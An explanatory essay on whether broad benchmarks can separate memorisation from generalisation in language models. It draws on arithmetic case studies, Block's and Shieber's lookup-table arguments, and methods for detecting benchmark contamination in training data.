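# Whether broad benchmarks can distinguish memorisation from generalisation in language models

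## What do memorisation, generalisation and breadth mean in a language model test?

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece. Its developers train it by adjusting the numbers in a network until the network predicts well how each passage in an enormous collection of text continues. The training data consists of this collection and the instructions, worked problems and graded answers that developers usually add in later rounds of training. Researchers compare the finished models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

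People use benchmark scores mainly to predict how a model will do on other work. How far a score supports that prediction depends on how the model got its right answers. It may have seen the same questions in training, learned from many similar ones, or acquired a method that also works on unfamiliar questions. One response to this uncertainty is to make the test so broad that the source of the answers no longer matters. Whether that can work depends on what we mean by memorisation, generalisation and breadth, which people often use loosely.

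Memorisation is answering a test question correctly because that question, or a close copy, was in the training data. Generalisation is answering correctly when the model could not have stored the answer from training. Breadth is how much of the range of possible tasks a test covers. Even a test with a million questions is narrow if they all test similar tasks.

### What a held-out score estimates

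*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the field's basic procedure as a simple trick. Developers split the data into a training set and a test set, use the training set however they like, and rank models on the test set. The test questions are called held-out questions because developers keep them out of training. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) uses an exam to explain why this matters. If a student has already seen the questions, a good mark is equally consistent with memorising and learning, so a good mark on different questions about the same material is much better evidence of learning.

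Holding questions out rules out one explanation of a high score, but it doesn't show how well the model will do elsewhere. A test's makers draw its questions from a test distribution, which is the range of possible questions together with how often each kind appears. If a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 held-out questions drawn at random, sampling theory puts its accuracy on that distribution at 90 per cent, give or take about two percentage points. This estimate applies only to questions drawn in the same way. Suppose 99 per cent of the distribution is an easy kind of question that the model always gets right, and 1 per cent is a hard kind that it always gets wrong. A test score of about 99 per cent would be correct, but the model would fail half the time for a user whose questions were split evenly between the two kinds.

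Researchers call such a change in the mix of cases a distribution shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 natural language processing papers, classifies generalisation experiments along five axes, one of which is the type of shift between training and testing. A claim that a model generalises is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kinds of cases the model was trained on and which kinds it was tested on.

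### One sum, several ways to get it

Addition, such as 147 + 255 = 402, illustrates the possibilities well because most readers know the correct method and can see where a substitute would fail.

Verbatim recall is at one end of the scale. For example, the training data contained the line "147 + 255 = 402" and the model reproduces its ending. A model that did this for every sum would amount to a lookup table, which stores an answer for each possible input. The table would need 810,000 entries to cover every pair of three-digit numbers and more than 10<sup>63</sup> to cover every pair of 32-digit numbers, so no training set could supply the larger table.

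A little further towards generalisation, the model uses the same stored line to answer "What is 255 plus 147?" or a story about 147 apples and 255 more. The stored line is a semantic duplicate of each question because it has the same content in different words. The model has to match the question to the stored line, but it still doesn't need to do any arithmetic.

A model can also add using templates and digit patterns. For example, numbers ending in 7 and 5 have a sum ending in 2, and a number near 150 plus a number near 250 is near 400. Rules like these give right answers to sums that no training text contained, so a model using them does generalise by the definition above, but they fail on particular kinds of sum. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a shortcut for writing a sum from left to right, as language models do, while checking only one column ahead for a carry. The shortcut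 succeeds for 147 + 293 because the tens digits, 4 and 9, make 13, so the hundreds column must receive a 1. For 147 + 255, the tens digits make 9, so the carry depends on the units. The shortcut ignores the units and therefore gets the first digit wrong half the time.

Carrying works for numbers of any length. Seven and five make 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. Four, five and the carried 1 make 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. One, two and the carried 1 make 4, which gives 402. This method still needs a small memorised table, the hundred sums of single digits that children learn by heart. Unlike the large table, these hundred facts cover every sum when combined with the carrying rule.

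Researchers who have studied the internal workings of models have mostly found mechanisms that fall between memorisation and generalisation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four models answered short sums without writing out any steps. In the model they studied most closely, about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers (some 1.5 per cent of the total) were enough to produce the right answers. Most of those units responded to a recognisable pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Many small effects like this added up to the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that it was neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

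Their finding casts doubt on an inference in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The paper reported that the model often failed to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation and had not memorised a table. The errors count against a table of whole sums, but they give little evidence about whether the model was carrying, since a collection of digit patterns makes the same mistakes.

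It is harder to tell whether later models memorise or generalise. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave leading models of 2025 random sums of one to 100 digits and asked for the answer alone. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run computer code. Many of the errors were what Bie and colleagues call close carries, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10 and the model carries wrongly or fails to carry. These errors appeared to be independent of one another. If a model has probability *p* of making an error on each close carry, it gets *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. With a 1 per cent error rate, it has an 82 per cent chance of getting 20 right. A person who carries carelessly would show the same decline, so failure on long numbers does not by itself show that a model relies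 on a memorised table or a collection of patterns. Models that write out their reasoning do include carrying steps, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) quotes lines such as "Write down 0, carry over 1".

### Counterfactual memorisation

A model can reproduce a text word for word without having memorised it. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". It may do so because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. In the largest models they examined from two older families, LLaMA and OPT, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that the usual word-for-word test labelled as memorised were consistent with the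 text being common in this way.

A better definition compares two situations. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of an item *x* as expected performance on *x* when it was in training, minus expected performance on *x* when it was not:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{performance on } x \mid \text{trained with } x] - \mathbb{E}[\text{performance on } x \mid \text{trained without } x]$$

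The word "expected" is needed because training involves chance. The same recipe gives slightly different models on slightly different data, so it is necessary to average over many models. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, each on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 of the 400 models were therefore trained on any given document and about 300 were not, and the same 400 models could be used for every document in the collection.

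In an invented example, 94 of the 100 models trained on the sum 147 + 255 answer 402, and 72 of the 300 models not trained on it also do. The score is 0.94 − 0.24 = 0.70, so most of the success comes from training on that particular sum. If the models had learned to carry, the two proportions might be 0.99 and 0.98, and the score would be 0.01.

A low score can also occur because the training data held many near-copies of a text. If it held 500 rewordings of the sum, removing one would change almost nothing, so the score would again be near zero even though every right answer might come from a stored copy. Zhang and colleagues found this effect in news text, where they measured about 0.65 for an unusual announcement printed in capital letters and about 0.04 for stock-market notices written to a template, of which the collection held many near-copies. This suited their aim of finding rare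 texts that a model had stored individually. Testing whether a benchmark question was memorised requires a different comparison, in which the question and all its close copies are removed together.

The definition also takes a lot of computation to apply. Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model 50 times to assess 50 items when they checked their own measure, which needs less computation, against it. Nobody will do that with a leading commercial model, so for such models the definition is mostly useful for specifying what the less demanding methods are meant to estimate.

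### Why a good learner stores single examples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that for many kinds of data a learner cannot do well on new cases without memorising. If so, memorisation and generalisation do not necessarily compete, although the calculation might suggest that they do.

Feldman's argument starts with how the data are distributed. Photographs of birds fall into many subgroups, such as common species in ordinary poses, rare species, odd angles, and birds half hidden by leaves. A few subgroups are large and a great many are tiny, which statisticians call a long tail. In a collection of *n* pictures, many subgroups will therefore appear exactly once. Feldman assumes that a learner can't label a subgroup reliably until it has seen at least one member. When a subgroup has only one picture, the rest of the data do not predict that picture's label, so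 the learner can use the picture only by memorising its label.

Storing the picture is worthwhile if its subgroup makes up around one *n*th of all pictures, because more members will probably turn up later. If the picture is an oddity that will never recur, storing it gains nothing. A learner cannot tell these cases apart from a single example, so if it refuses to store oddities, it will also lose the useful rare examples. The best policy is therefore to store them all, including some with wrong labels. Feldman calculates the loss from not doing so for a standard long-tailed distribution with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one from their subgroup, and a learner that does not fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable.

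In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for the effect in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted about 32 per cent of the training pictures as substantially memorised. Removing those pictures from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random selection. That gap is modest. The stronger evidence is that a single memorised training picture made a significant difference for 1,298 of the test pictures. In most of the pairs that Feldman and Zhang inspected, the two pictures looked obviously alike.

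Applied to language models, this argument assumes that nothing else in the data gives the answer away. That is plausible for obscure facts, irregular words and exceptions to rules, but much less so for addition, where one method covers every case and storing a sum adds nothing. A network can also move from memorising to generalising during training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) recounts a 2023 experiment with modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), in which a network first memorised its examples, then learned a general procedure, and finally discarded the memorised part. Storing examples need not harm generalisation in the meantime. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the research, describes networks that memorise oddities but still apply the common pattern to any new case that isn't close to one of them.

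A model may answer a held-out question correctly by relying on a single similar example stored from its training data. Whether that is memorisation depends on how similar the example must be to count as a close copy, and no definition sets that threshold.

### Three ways to widen a test

People who call for broader benchmarks may want more questions of the same kind, more subjects, or more variation in the features that distinguish one possible method of answering from another.

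More questions of the same kind make the score more precise, but they do not help to tell the methods apart if the revealing cases are rare. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) shows this with small networks that add 32-digit numbers. The networks are masked diffusion models, which fill in the digits of an answer in any order. In a column whose two digits add up to 9, the outgoing carry equals the incoming one, so a run of such columns can pass a carry a long way. With random digits, one column in ten adds up to 9, and long runs almost never occur. A network trained in the standard way solved all of 10,000 ordinary sums and 99.2 per cent of sums with a run of at least 28 such columns. Another, whose training gave extra weight to the digits that were already easy for it, solved 99.9 per cent of the ordinary sums but only 2.6 per cent of those with long runs.

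Neither network could have stored the ordinary answers, because there are far too many possible sums. Both therefore generalise, and an ordinary held-out test barely distinguishes them. A larger test would not help, because a run of 28 starts at any given column with a probability of one in 10<sup>28</sup>, so a billion random sums would almost certainly contain none. A sum with such a run is a tail case, meaning one that ordinary sampling seldom includes, so it has to be added to a test deliberately.

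Most people call a benchmark broad if it covers many subjects. MMLU, released in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. A model that knew only one field would do badly on it. But the questions all have the same format, and many came from practice exams on the internet, so a model that had memorised such material could improve in many subjects at once. BIG-bench, released in 2022, also varies the form of the task, with more than 200 tasks from several hundred contributors. This variety makes it easier to notice shallow generalisation, in which a model improves on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

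Adding variation in the features that separate candidate methods means working out how the methods would differ, then writing questions on which they give different answers. For addition, such questions use longer numbers, long runs of carries, or the same sum in another order or notation. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier work in which models that were good at standard addition did poorly when the sums used unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. A few hundred such questions can distinguish methods that a million random sums would not. The test's makers must have a fair idea of what the alternative methods are, which is easy with addition but much harder with legal advice or medical diagnosis.

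Comparing the kinds of question also helps to show whether a network is matching patterns or carrying correctly apart from random slips. A network of the second kind would have to slip on roughly one close carry in eight for its accuracy to fall to 2.6 per cent on runs of 28. It would then also fail about half of ordinary 32-digit sums, which contain about six close carries each. Kim and No's network failed one in a thousand of these. Unlike random slips, a shortcut that ignores distant columns can explain both figures.

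Composite indices combine the results of many benchmarks into one number. This makes a comparison even broader, but it can hide this kind of evidence. In a plain average of 40 benchmarks, a fall from 99 to 3 per cent on the only benchmark that distinguishes the methods lowers the index by 2.4 points.

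## If a test is broad enough, does it matter how the answers were produced?

Someone who asks a language model to check a contract needs the answer to be right. If the model correctly answers everything this person will ever ask, it makes no difference to them whether it memorised the answers or worked them out. This is the main reason to think that the source of the answers doesn't matter if a test is broad enough.

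The weak point of the argument is its condition, because nobody can put all of a user's future questions to a model in advance. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026, describes benchmarks as proxies for this reason. It says that trying every possible input is infeasible, so a benchmark has to use a representative set of examples. This leaves two questions. The first is whether the source of the answers matters even when all of them are right, which philosophers have argued about since 1950. The second is whether, without knowing anything about their source, we can use a test to show that the answers will go on being right.

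### Judging by behaviour alone

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing held that if the judge can't, we should treat the machine as thinking. He wanted more than a single pass, which could be luck. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which he said that each jury should judge many times and should sometimes face a real man, so that it could not safely answer "machine" every time.

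The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, we could be sure a machine thinks only by being that machine, and that the same is true of other people. Konigsberg (2026) replies in *Beyond Behavior* that we have much more evidence about other people. When someone reports a pain, we also know that they have a nervous system and a childhood similar to ours and share our evolutionary history, whereas with a machine we have only its behaviour to go on.

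A bar exam is a usable test of a human candidate partly because the examiners know how people study and how little they can memorise. They have no such knowledge about a language model, so the same mark supports a weaker conclusion.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended Turing's test in 1985 as "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and challenged anyone to improve on it. According to Shieber, opponents of the test think of intelligence as something like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy can fake the symptoms without being ill. Supporters think of it as something like fluency in Italian. It makes no sense to say that a man who has talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian is only pretending to be fluent.

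Like Turing's test, benchmarks judge only the answers, however many subjects they cover. MMLU and BIG-bench widened the range of tasks, and the later HELM suite added measures such as robustness and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy). *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) observes that all three still measure what models produce, not how they produce it.

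### Bringing every common task into training

A more recent argument is that developers can collect or generate examples of everything people commonly ask for and train the model on those, so it doesn't need to cope with unfamiliar tasks. Researchers call this bringing the tasks in-distribution, because users' questions then fall within the range of the training data. Even if the model's generalisation were shallow throughout, its users would seldom find out.

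Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, raise this as a fundamental objection to their own project, which searches training data for semantic duplicates of benchmark questions. They cite a 2024 post by the AI researcher François Chollet, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview with the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, and *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper by Gavin Leech (also a co-author of the 2026 paper) and colleagues. They concede that the usefulness of language models supports the objection. If the models work, it may not matter in practice that they generalise only shallowly.

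Spiesberger and colleagues call the objection valid and make two replies. The first is that developers who train on effectively everything in the test should say that they have given up the check on whether their model generalises. In the standard theory of machine learning, known as empirical risk minimisation, training selects the model that makes the fewest errors on a sample, on the expectation that it will also do well on new cases from the same source. Developers can check that expectation only with questions held out of training.

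Their other reply is that even perfect "hidden interpolation" may not be equivalent in practice to generalising beyond the training distribution. Interpolation means filling gaps between known examples, and it is hidden if nobody can tell from the results that this is all the model does. An earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), added that being explicit about which of the two a model is doing is therefore crucial.

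The point about reporting matters to anyone who reads a benchmark score as a measure of performance on unseen material. It doesn't matter to the person with the contract, who is not harmed when a developer departs from a theory's assumptions. The point about interpolation does affect that person, but Spiesberger and colleagues word it cautiously, saying that the two "may not" be equivalent and citing earlier theoretical work. Their own experiments give it some support, because training on near-copies mostly did not raise scores on related benchmarks, though they admit that those benchmarks were imperfect controls.

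For example, a developer could include every sum of two three-digit numbers in the training data. A model that had memorised the sums would then serve a shopkeeper whose prices never exceed £999 as well as one that had learned to carry digits. If the shop started selling something for £1,200, only the model that carries would still be reliable, and the other model's earlier answers would have given no warning.

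The plan therefore depends heavily on what counts as "common". Developers learn which tasks are common from past requests, but requests change, partly because people give harder work to a model that has done well on easy work. The plan is sound for a stable job with a limited range of cases, but much less useful to someone whose work keeps changing.

### A machine with every conversation on file

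Suppose a model's training data included every possible question. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine much like this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) and argued that it would not be intelligent at all. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

Block was attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of verbal replies to any sequence of verbal stimuli. He had improved this definition on his opponents' behalf by leaving out the human judge, because judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block's definition also requires sensible replies to everything a questioner might say, not only to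 what one questioner happens to ask. No benchmark is that broad, so if a system could meet this standard without intelligence, it could also pass any benchmark without intelligence.

The argument runs as follows.

1. English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible conversations lasting an hour or less is finite.
2. In some of these conversations, everything that one of the parties says is sensible. A large and clever team with a very large grant could in principle list them all. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
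3. A simple machine holds the list. When the questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way for the hour.
4. The machine can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, so the definition counts it as intelligent.
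5. All it does is search a list. In Block's phrase it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and if it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun.

He concludes that the definition is wrong, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

The argument depends mostly on its last step. Block supports it with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn his method, we stop taking the games as evidence of Jones's ability. Block would call Martians intelligent even if they processed information quite differently from us. He requires only that the processing have a minimum of "richness", and he admits that he can't explain much about what that is. This makes his argument hard to apply to a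 language model, which plainly does more than search a list, because Block doesn't say how much more would be enough.

Two later critics attacked the same step. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argued in 2005 that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in 2014 that the table's origin matters. If someone had a computational model of a human mind, automatic rules for transforming programs could in principle turn it into a table with the same behaviour. Anyone willing to credit the model with mental states could not then dismiss the table without further argument.

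How the machine works matters even to a user who doesn't care whether it thinks, because it determines where the machine will fail. For an hour it would answer as well as Aunt Bertha, but after that it would have no more answers. It also can't discuss anything that happened after the team finished recording. Block accepts this, noting that an intelligent castaway would be equally ignorant of the news. Hour-long tests would never reveal the first failure, however many a buyer ran and however varied the questions were, but anyone who knew about the list could predict it.

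### How long could such a machine last?

Block knew that his machine was absurdly large. He took an old estimate that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of 20 words and assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He argued that the size doesn't matter, because a machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition.

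Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts that reply and asks for something weaker than logical proof. A test can fail to establish a general capacity in two ways. One is luck, since monkeys typing at random could in principle produce an hour of good conversation. Repeating the test makes a lucky pass less likely. If a system would fail in one in ten of the conversations that a judge might start, its chance of getting through 50 chosen at random is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about half a per cent. Computer scientists call a series of exchanges that convinces a questioner in this way an interactive proof. The chance of error can be made as small as anyone likes, but never zero.

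The other way is memorisation. Block's machine has the capacity to reply sensibly, so repeating the test would not expose it. Its peculiarity is its size, which grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Dennett therefore proposed that the capacity should count as intelligence only if the system avoids this exponential growth. Block answered that this condition is about internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has conceded his main point. Shieber still finds the condition useful because we can check it without opening the machine. Given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, no machine that passes a reasonably long test can be exponentially large. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and leaves open that another argument against the test might succeed.

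The calculation in Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, makes "reasonably long" precise. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. Shieber assumes that English carries about one bit per character, a deliberately low estimate. At five characters a word and 200 words a minute, a conversation conveys information at a rate β of about 16.7 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so a test of *t* seconds allows 2<sup>β*t*</sup> of them.

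A spherical store of radius *r* holds α*r*<sup>3</sup> bits, where α is the storage density multiplied by 4π/3, the constant for the volume of a sphere. If each conversation takes up at least one bit, the store can cover all of them only while 2<sup>β*t*</sup> is no greater than α*r*<sup>3</sup>. Taking logarithms gives the longest test that the machine can pass:

$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

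Shieber then makes the store as large as he can, filling the universe with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of roughly 10<sup>−35</sup> metres. This store holds about 5 × 10<sup>183</sup> bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, and dividing 610 by 16.7 gives a little under 37 seconds.

Because of the logarithm, even large changes in the inputs barely affect this result. A universe with ten times the radius would add 0.6 seconds. The calculation contains an error in converting metres to Planck lengths, which overstates the density by a factor of about 18, but correcting it subtracts only a quarter of a second.

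A store that size would also be too slow. No signal travels faster than light, so in a 37-second test the machine could not use anything stored more than 37 light-seconds away. A store with that radius could hold enough answers for only 27.2 seconds, which reduces the useful radius again. Repeating the calculation brings the limit to 27.1 seconds. Shieber also calculates times for smaller stores, and the last column below converts his times into words at 200 a minute.

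| Store | Longest test | Words exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 s | 122 |
| The largest store that signals can cross in time | 27.1 s | 90 |
| One light-second in radius | 26.2 s | 87 |
| The size of the Earth | 25.2 s | 84 |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 s | 77 |
| One mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 s | 19 |

Only the last row uses a density that engineers might recognise. A ball of storage two miles across would run out of replies after about 19 words.

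### From a complete table to a language model

This limit also applies to language models. People give them several hundred words of their own and get a sensible reply, so no model's general performance can come from a complete table of conversations. Language models also have far less storage than the smallest of Shieber's stores.

He counts every wording as a separate conversation, whereas a language model can treat many wordings as one. But even if half the information in each sentence made no difference to the right reply, the limit for a store the size of the universe would only double, to about 73 seconds. A system that recognises which wordings are equivalent is also doing more than looking things up.

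However, the calculation doesn't rule out a partial table combined with learned patterns, because such a system doesn't have to grow exponentially. Block described a machine like this in his reply to the objection about size. He argued that most people in a long test would misread sentences, get bored or ramble, so a machine that only has to match them could store relatively few conversations and use a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's for the rest. The bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found for short sums also falls between a table and a general method, and it doesn't have to grow exponentially either.

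Repeated sampling is likely to expose such a system only if its tricks fail often enough on the questions a judge asks. Kim and No's network got about one in a thousand ordinary sums wrong, so it would have had a 95 per cent chance of getting 50 of them right in a row. A judge who took that as proof of a general ability to add would have been wrong, because the network failed on sums with long runs of carries.

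Benchmarks raise a further difficulty that conversations don't. Shieber's judge can ask anything and choose each question based on the last answer, whereas a benchmark is a fixed and usually public list, so a lookup table only needs entries for the questions on it. For 15,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, two bits are enough to store each answer, and 64 more are ample to recognise each question. The table would take up about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is less than most photographs on a phone.

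A benchmark ten times as broad would need a table ten times as large, which is still tiny. Shieber's machine runs out of room because it needs an answer to every question a judge might ask, and the number of possible questions doubles with every extra bit of conversation. How many questions the judge does ask hardly matters. Covering more subjects therefore doesn't give a fixed benchmark any protection from his result. A benchmark gets some protection if its makers draw the questions after training has finished, from a range too large for any developer to have stored answers to all of it. A high score is then good evidence of a capacity that extends across that range.

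### Can better questions reveal the method?

Konigsberg argues that no benchmark, however hard, clean or broad, can show how a model produced its answers, because benchmarks record only the answers. The same answer may come from a mechanism that breaks the problem into parts and applies a principle to each, one that matches the question to a stored example, one that exploits the multiple-choice format, or a mixture that nobody has named.

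Different mechanisms can give the same answers on a test, and Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a stored table, is the extreme example. But how many mechanisms a test leaves possible depends on its questions. With addition, correct answers to long random sums rule out a table of whole sums, and correct answers to sums with long runs of carries rule out shortcuts that ignore distant columns. More than one mechanism may remain, but they will all give the same answers to every question on the test, and to many others if the questions were well chosen.

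Konigsberg's own evidence supports the same conclusion. He cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other models of the time fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers found this by choosing better questions. They still gave these to the models and marked the answers, as any benchmark does, although Konigsberg says they went beyond the behavioural framework.

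He also proposes a test that includes both problems with familiar structure and new content and problems with new structure and familiar content. A system that applies principles should cope with the first kind and struggle with the second, and he expects a memoriser to do the reverse. Researchers could already publish such a test as a benchmark. His argument is therefore a strong objection to inferring a system's method from a single score, but a much weaker objection to comparing scores across questions varied for that purpose.

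His comparison with psychology suggests another improvement. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. The time people took rose linearly with the angle between the drawings, by about a second for every 60 degrees, as though they were turning the object in their minds. Recording only whether answers were right would not have revealed this pattern. Response times are still behaviour, but benchmarks seldom use them. Konigsberg would also have researchers examine models' internal workings, which would provide evidence other than behaviour.

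His best argument for finding out how the answers were produced is a medical example in which two diagnostic tools have the same benchmark score. One works out what a patient's symptoms mean in combination, and the other matches the patient to similar cases from its training data. They will give the same diagnosis for every patient who resembles those cases, so a clinic that sees only such patients has no reason to prefer either. They may give different diagnoses for a patient whose combination of symptoms appears nowhere in the medical literature. A hospital that chooses between the tools on the score alone has to assume that it will never see such a patient.

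## How can one find out whether a model had already seen the answers?

It is hard to establish how a model reached an answer, but whether the test questions were in its training data is a matter of fact. If they were, the benchmark is contaminated, and a high score on it may come from memory.

The available methods depend on what the investigator can access. Developers can search their own training data. Anyone who can download a model can calculate the probability it assigns to a given text. With most commercial models, outsiders can examine only the replies.

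### Searching the training data

The usual method is to search the training data for runs of consecutive words from the test question. A question might read, "Maria buys three notebooks at four pounds each and pays with a twenty pound note. How much change does she get?" It has 21 words, which make 14 overlapping runs of eight. A program searches for each run and flags the question if it finds enough of them.

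Suppose the training data holds a copy with "apiece" in place of "each". Eight of the 14 runs include that word, so the other six still match. If the copy also has "banknote" in place of "note", no eight-word run matches, although the problem is clearly the same. A full paraphrase, such as "A customer hands over £20 for three £4 notebooks. What should the cashier give back?", doesn't share even two consecutive words with the original. Checking for shorter runs would catch more copies but also cause more false alarms. Even the eight-word run "which of the following is the best example" appears in many unrelated exam questions.

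Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders sometimes search the web for the test questions instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question if the search results contained more than 30 per cent of its eight-word sequences and also the text of the correct answer. They flagged 13.8 per cent of the questions, which shows that those questions were online but not that a developer trained on them. The figures for single subjects, such as 66.7 per cent for philosophy, are unreliable because each is based on only nine questions.

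Finding paraphrases requires a search by meaning. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows, measures how alike the passages are, and is 1 when the arrows point the same way. The investigator converts every test question and every passage of training data, finds the passages closest to each question, and has a person or another model judge whether they match. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, use such a filter to remove near-identical questions from benchmarks they generated. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates.

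The judging step is needed because embeddings reflect topic and phrasing more than the exact problem. A passage in which Maria buys five notebooks at two pounds each would have an embedding very close to the original's, but her change would be £10, not £8, so someone has to decide whether it counts as a copy.

### Using the model's probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training raises the probability of the text in the training data, so if a model gives a text an unusually high probability, that text may have been in the data. Researchers call this kind of reasoning membership inference.

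Plain, predictable text also has a high probability. Min-K% Prob, a method from 2024, tries to avoid this problem by looking only at the least probable tokens. It assumes that a memorised text is less likely to contain tokens with very low probability (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*). The program calculates the probability of each token given the ones before it, keeps the lowest K per cent, and averages their logarithms.

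For example, if K is 20 and the text is ten tokens long, the program keeps two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, the average natural logarithm is about −5.8. If the model had seen the text and training had raised those probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the average would be about −1.4. The method would also give a high average to an unseen question in stock phrasing, which has no surprising words. It can miss a question that the model saw once and hardly learned.

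Oren and colleagues proposed a different test in 2023, based on the order of the questions. A benchmark is usually published as a file, and the order of questions in the file is often arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other. The investigator therefore calculates the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the model has never seen the file, there is a 1 per cent chance that the published order will be the most probable of the 100.

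This avoids having to decide how high a probability is suspicious, but it detects a leak only if the model saw the questions in their original order. If they entered the training data one at a time, through forum posts or study guides, the model couldn't have learned that order. The test also covers the file as a whole and doesn't identify which questions the model learned. It can give a false positive if the order isn't arbitrary, since a model might assign a higher probability to questions sorted by topic without having seen them.

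### Detection after reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers usually give them two further rounds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and the training program rewards those that reach the right answer. An outsider looking for leaks has the benchmark's questions and answers but not the worked solutions, and reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to reproduce any fixed text.

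In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on data that included worked solutions to half the questions in each of six benchmarks, and used the other half as unseen questions. A detector is usually measured by how often it scores a randomly chosen seen question above a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. After fine-tuning, the best method, LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model, reached 89 per cent. A simpler method based on the average probability of the text reached 75 per cent.

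Wang and colleagues then briefly trained the model on other questions using reinforcement learning. LiRA fell to 80 per cent and the simpler method to 61 per cent, although the model kept most of the gain in scores from the leaked questions. In a longer run, the simpler method and Min-K% Prob fell to around 50 per cent.

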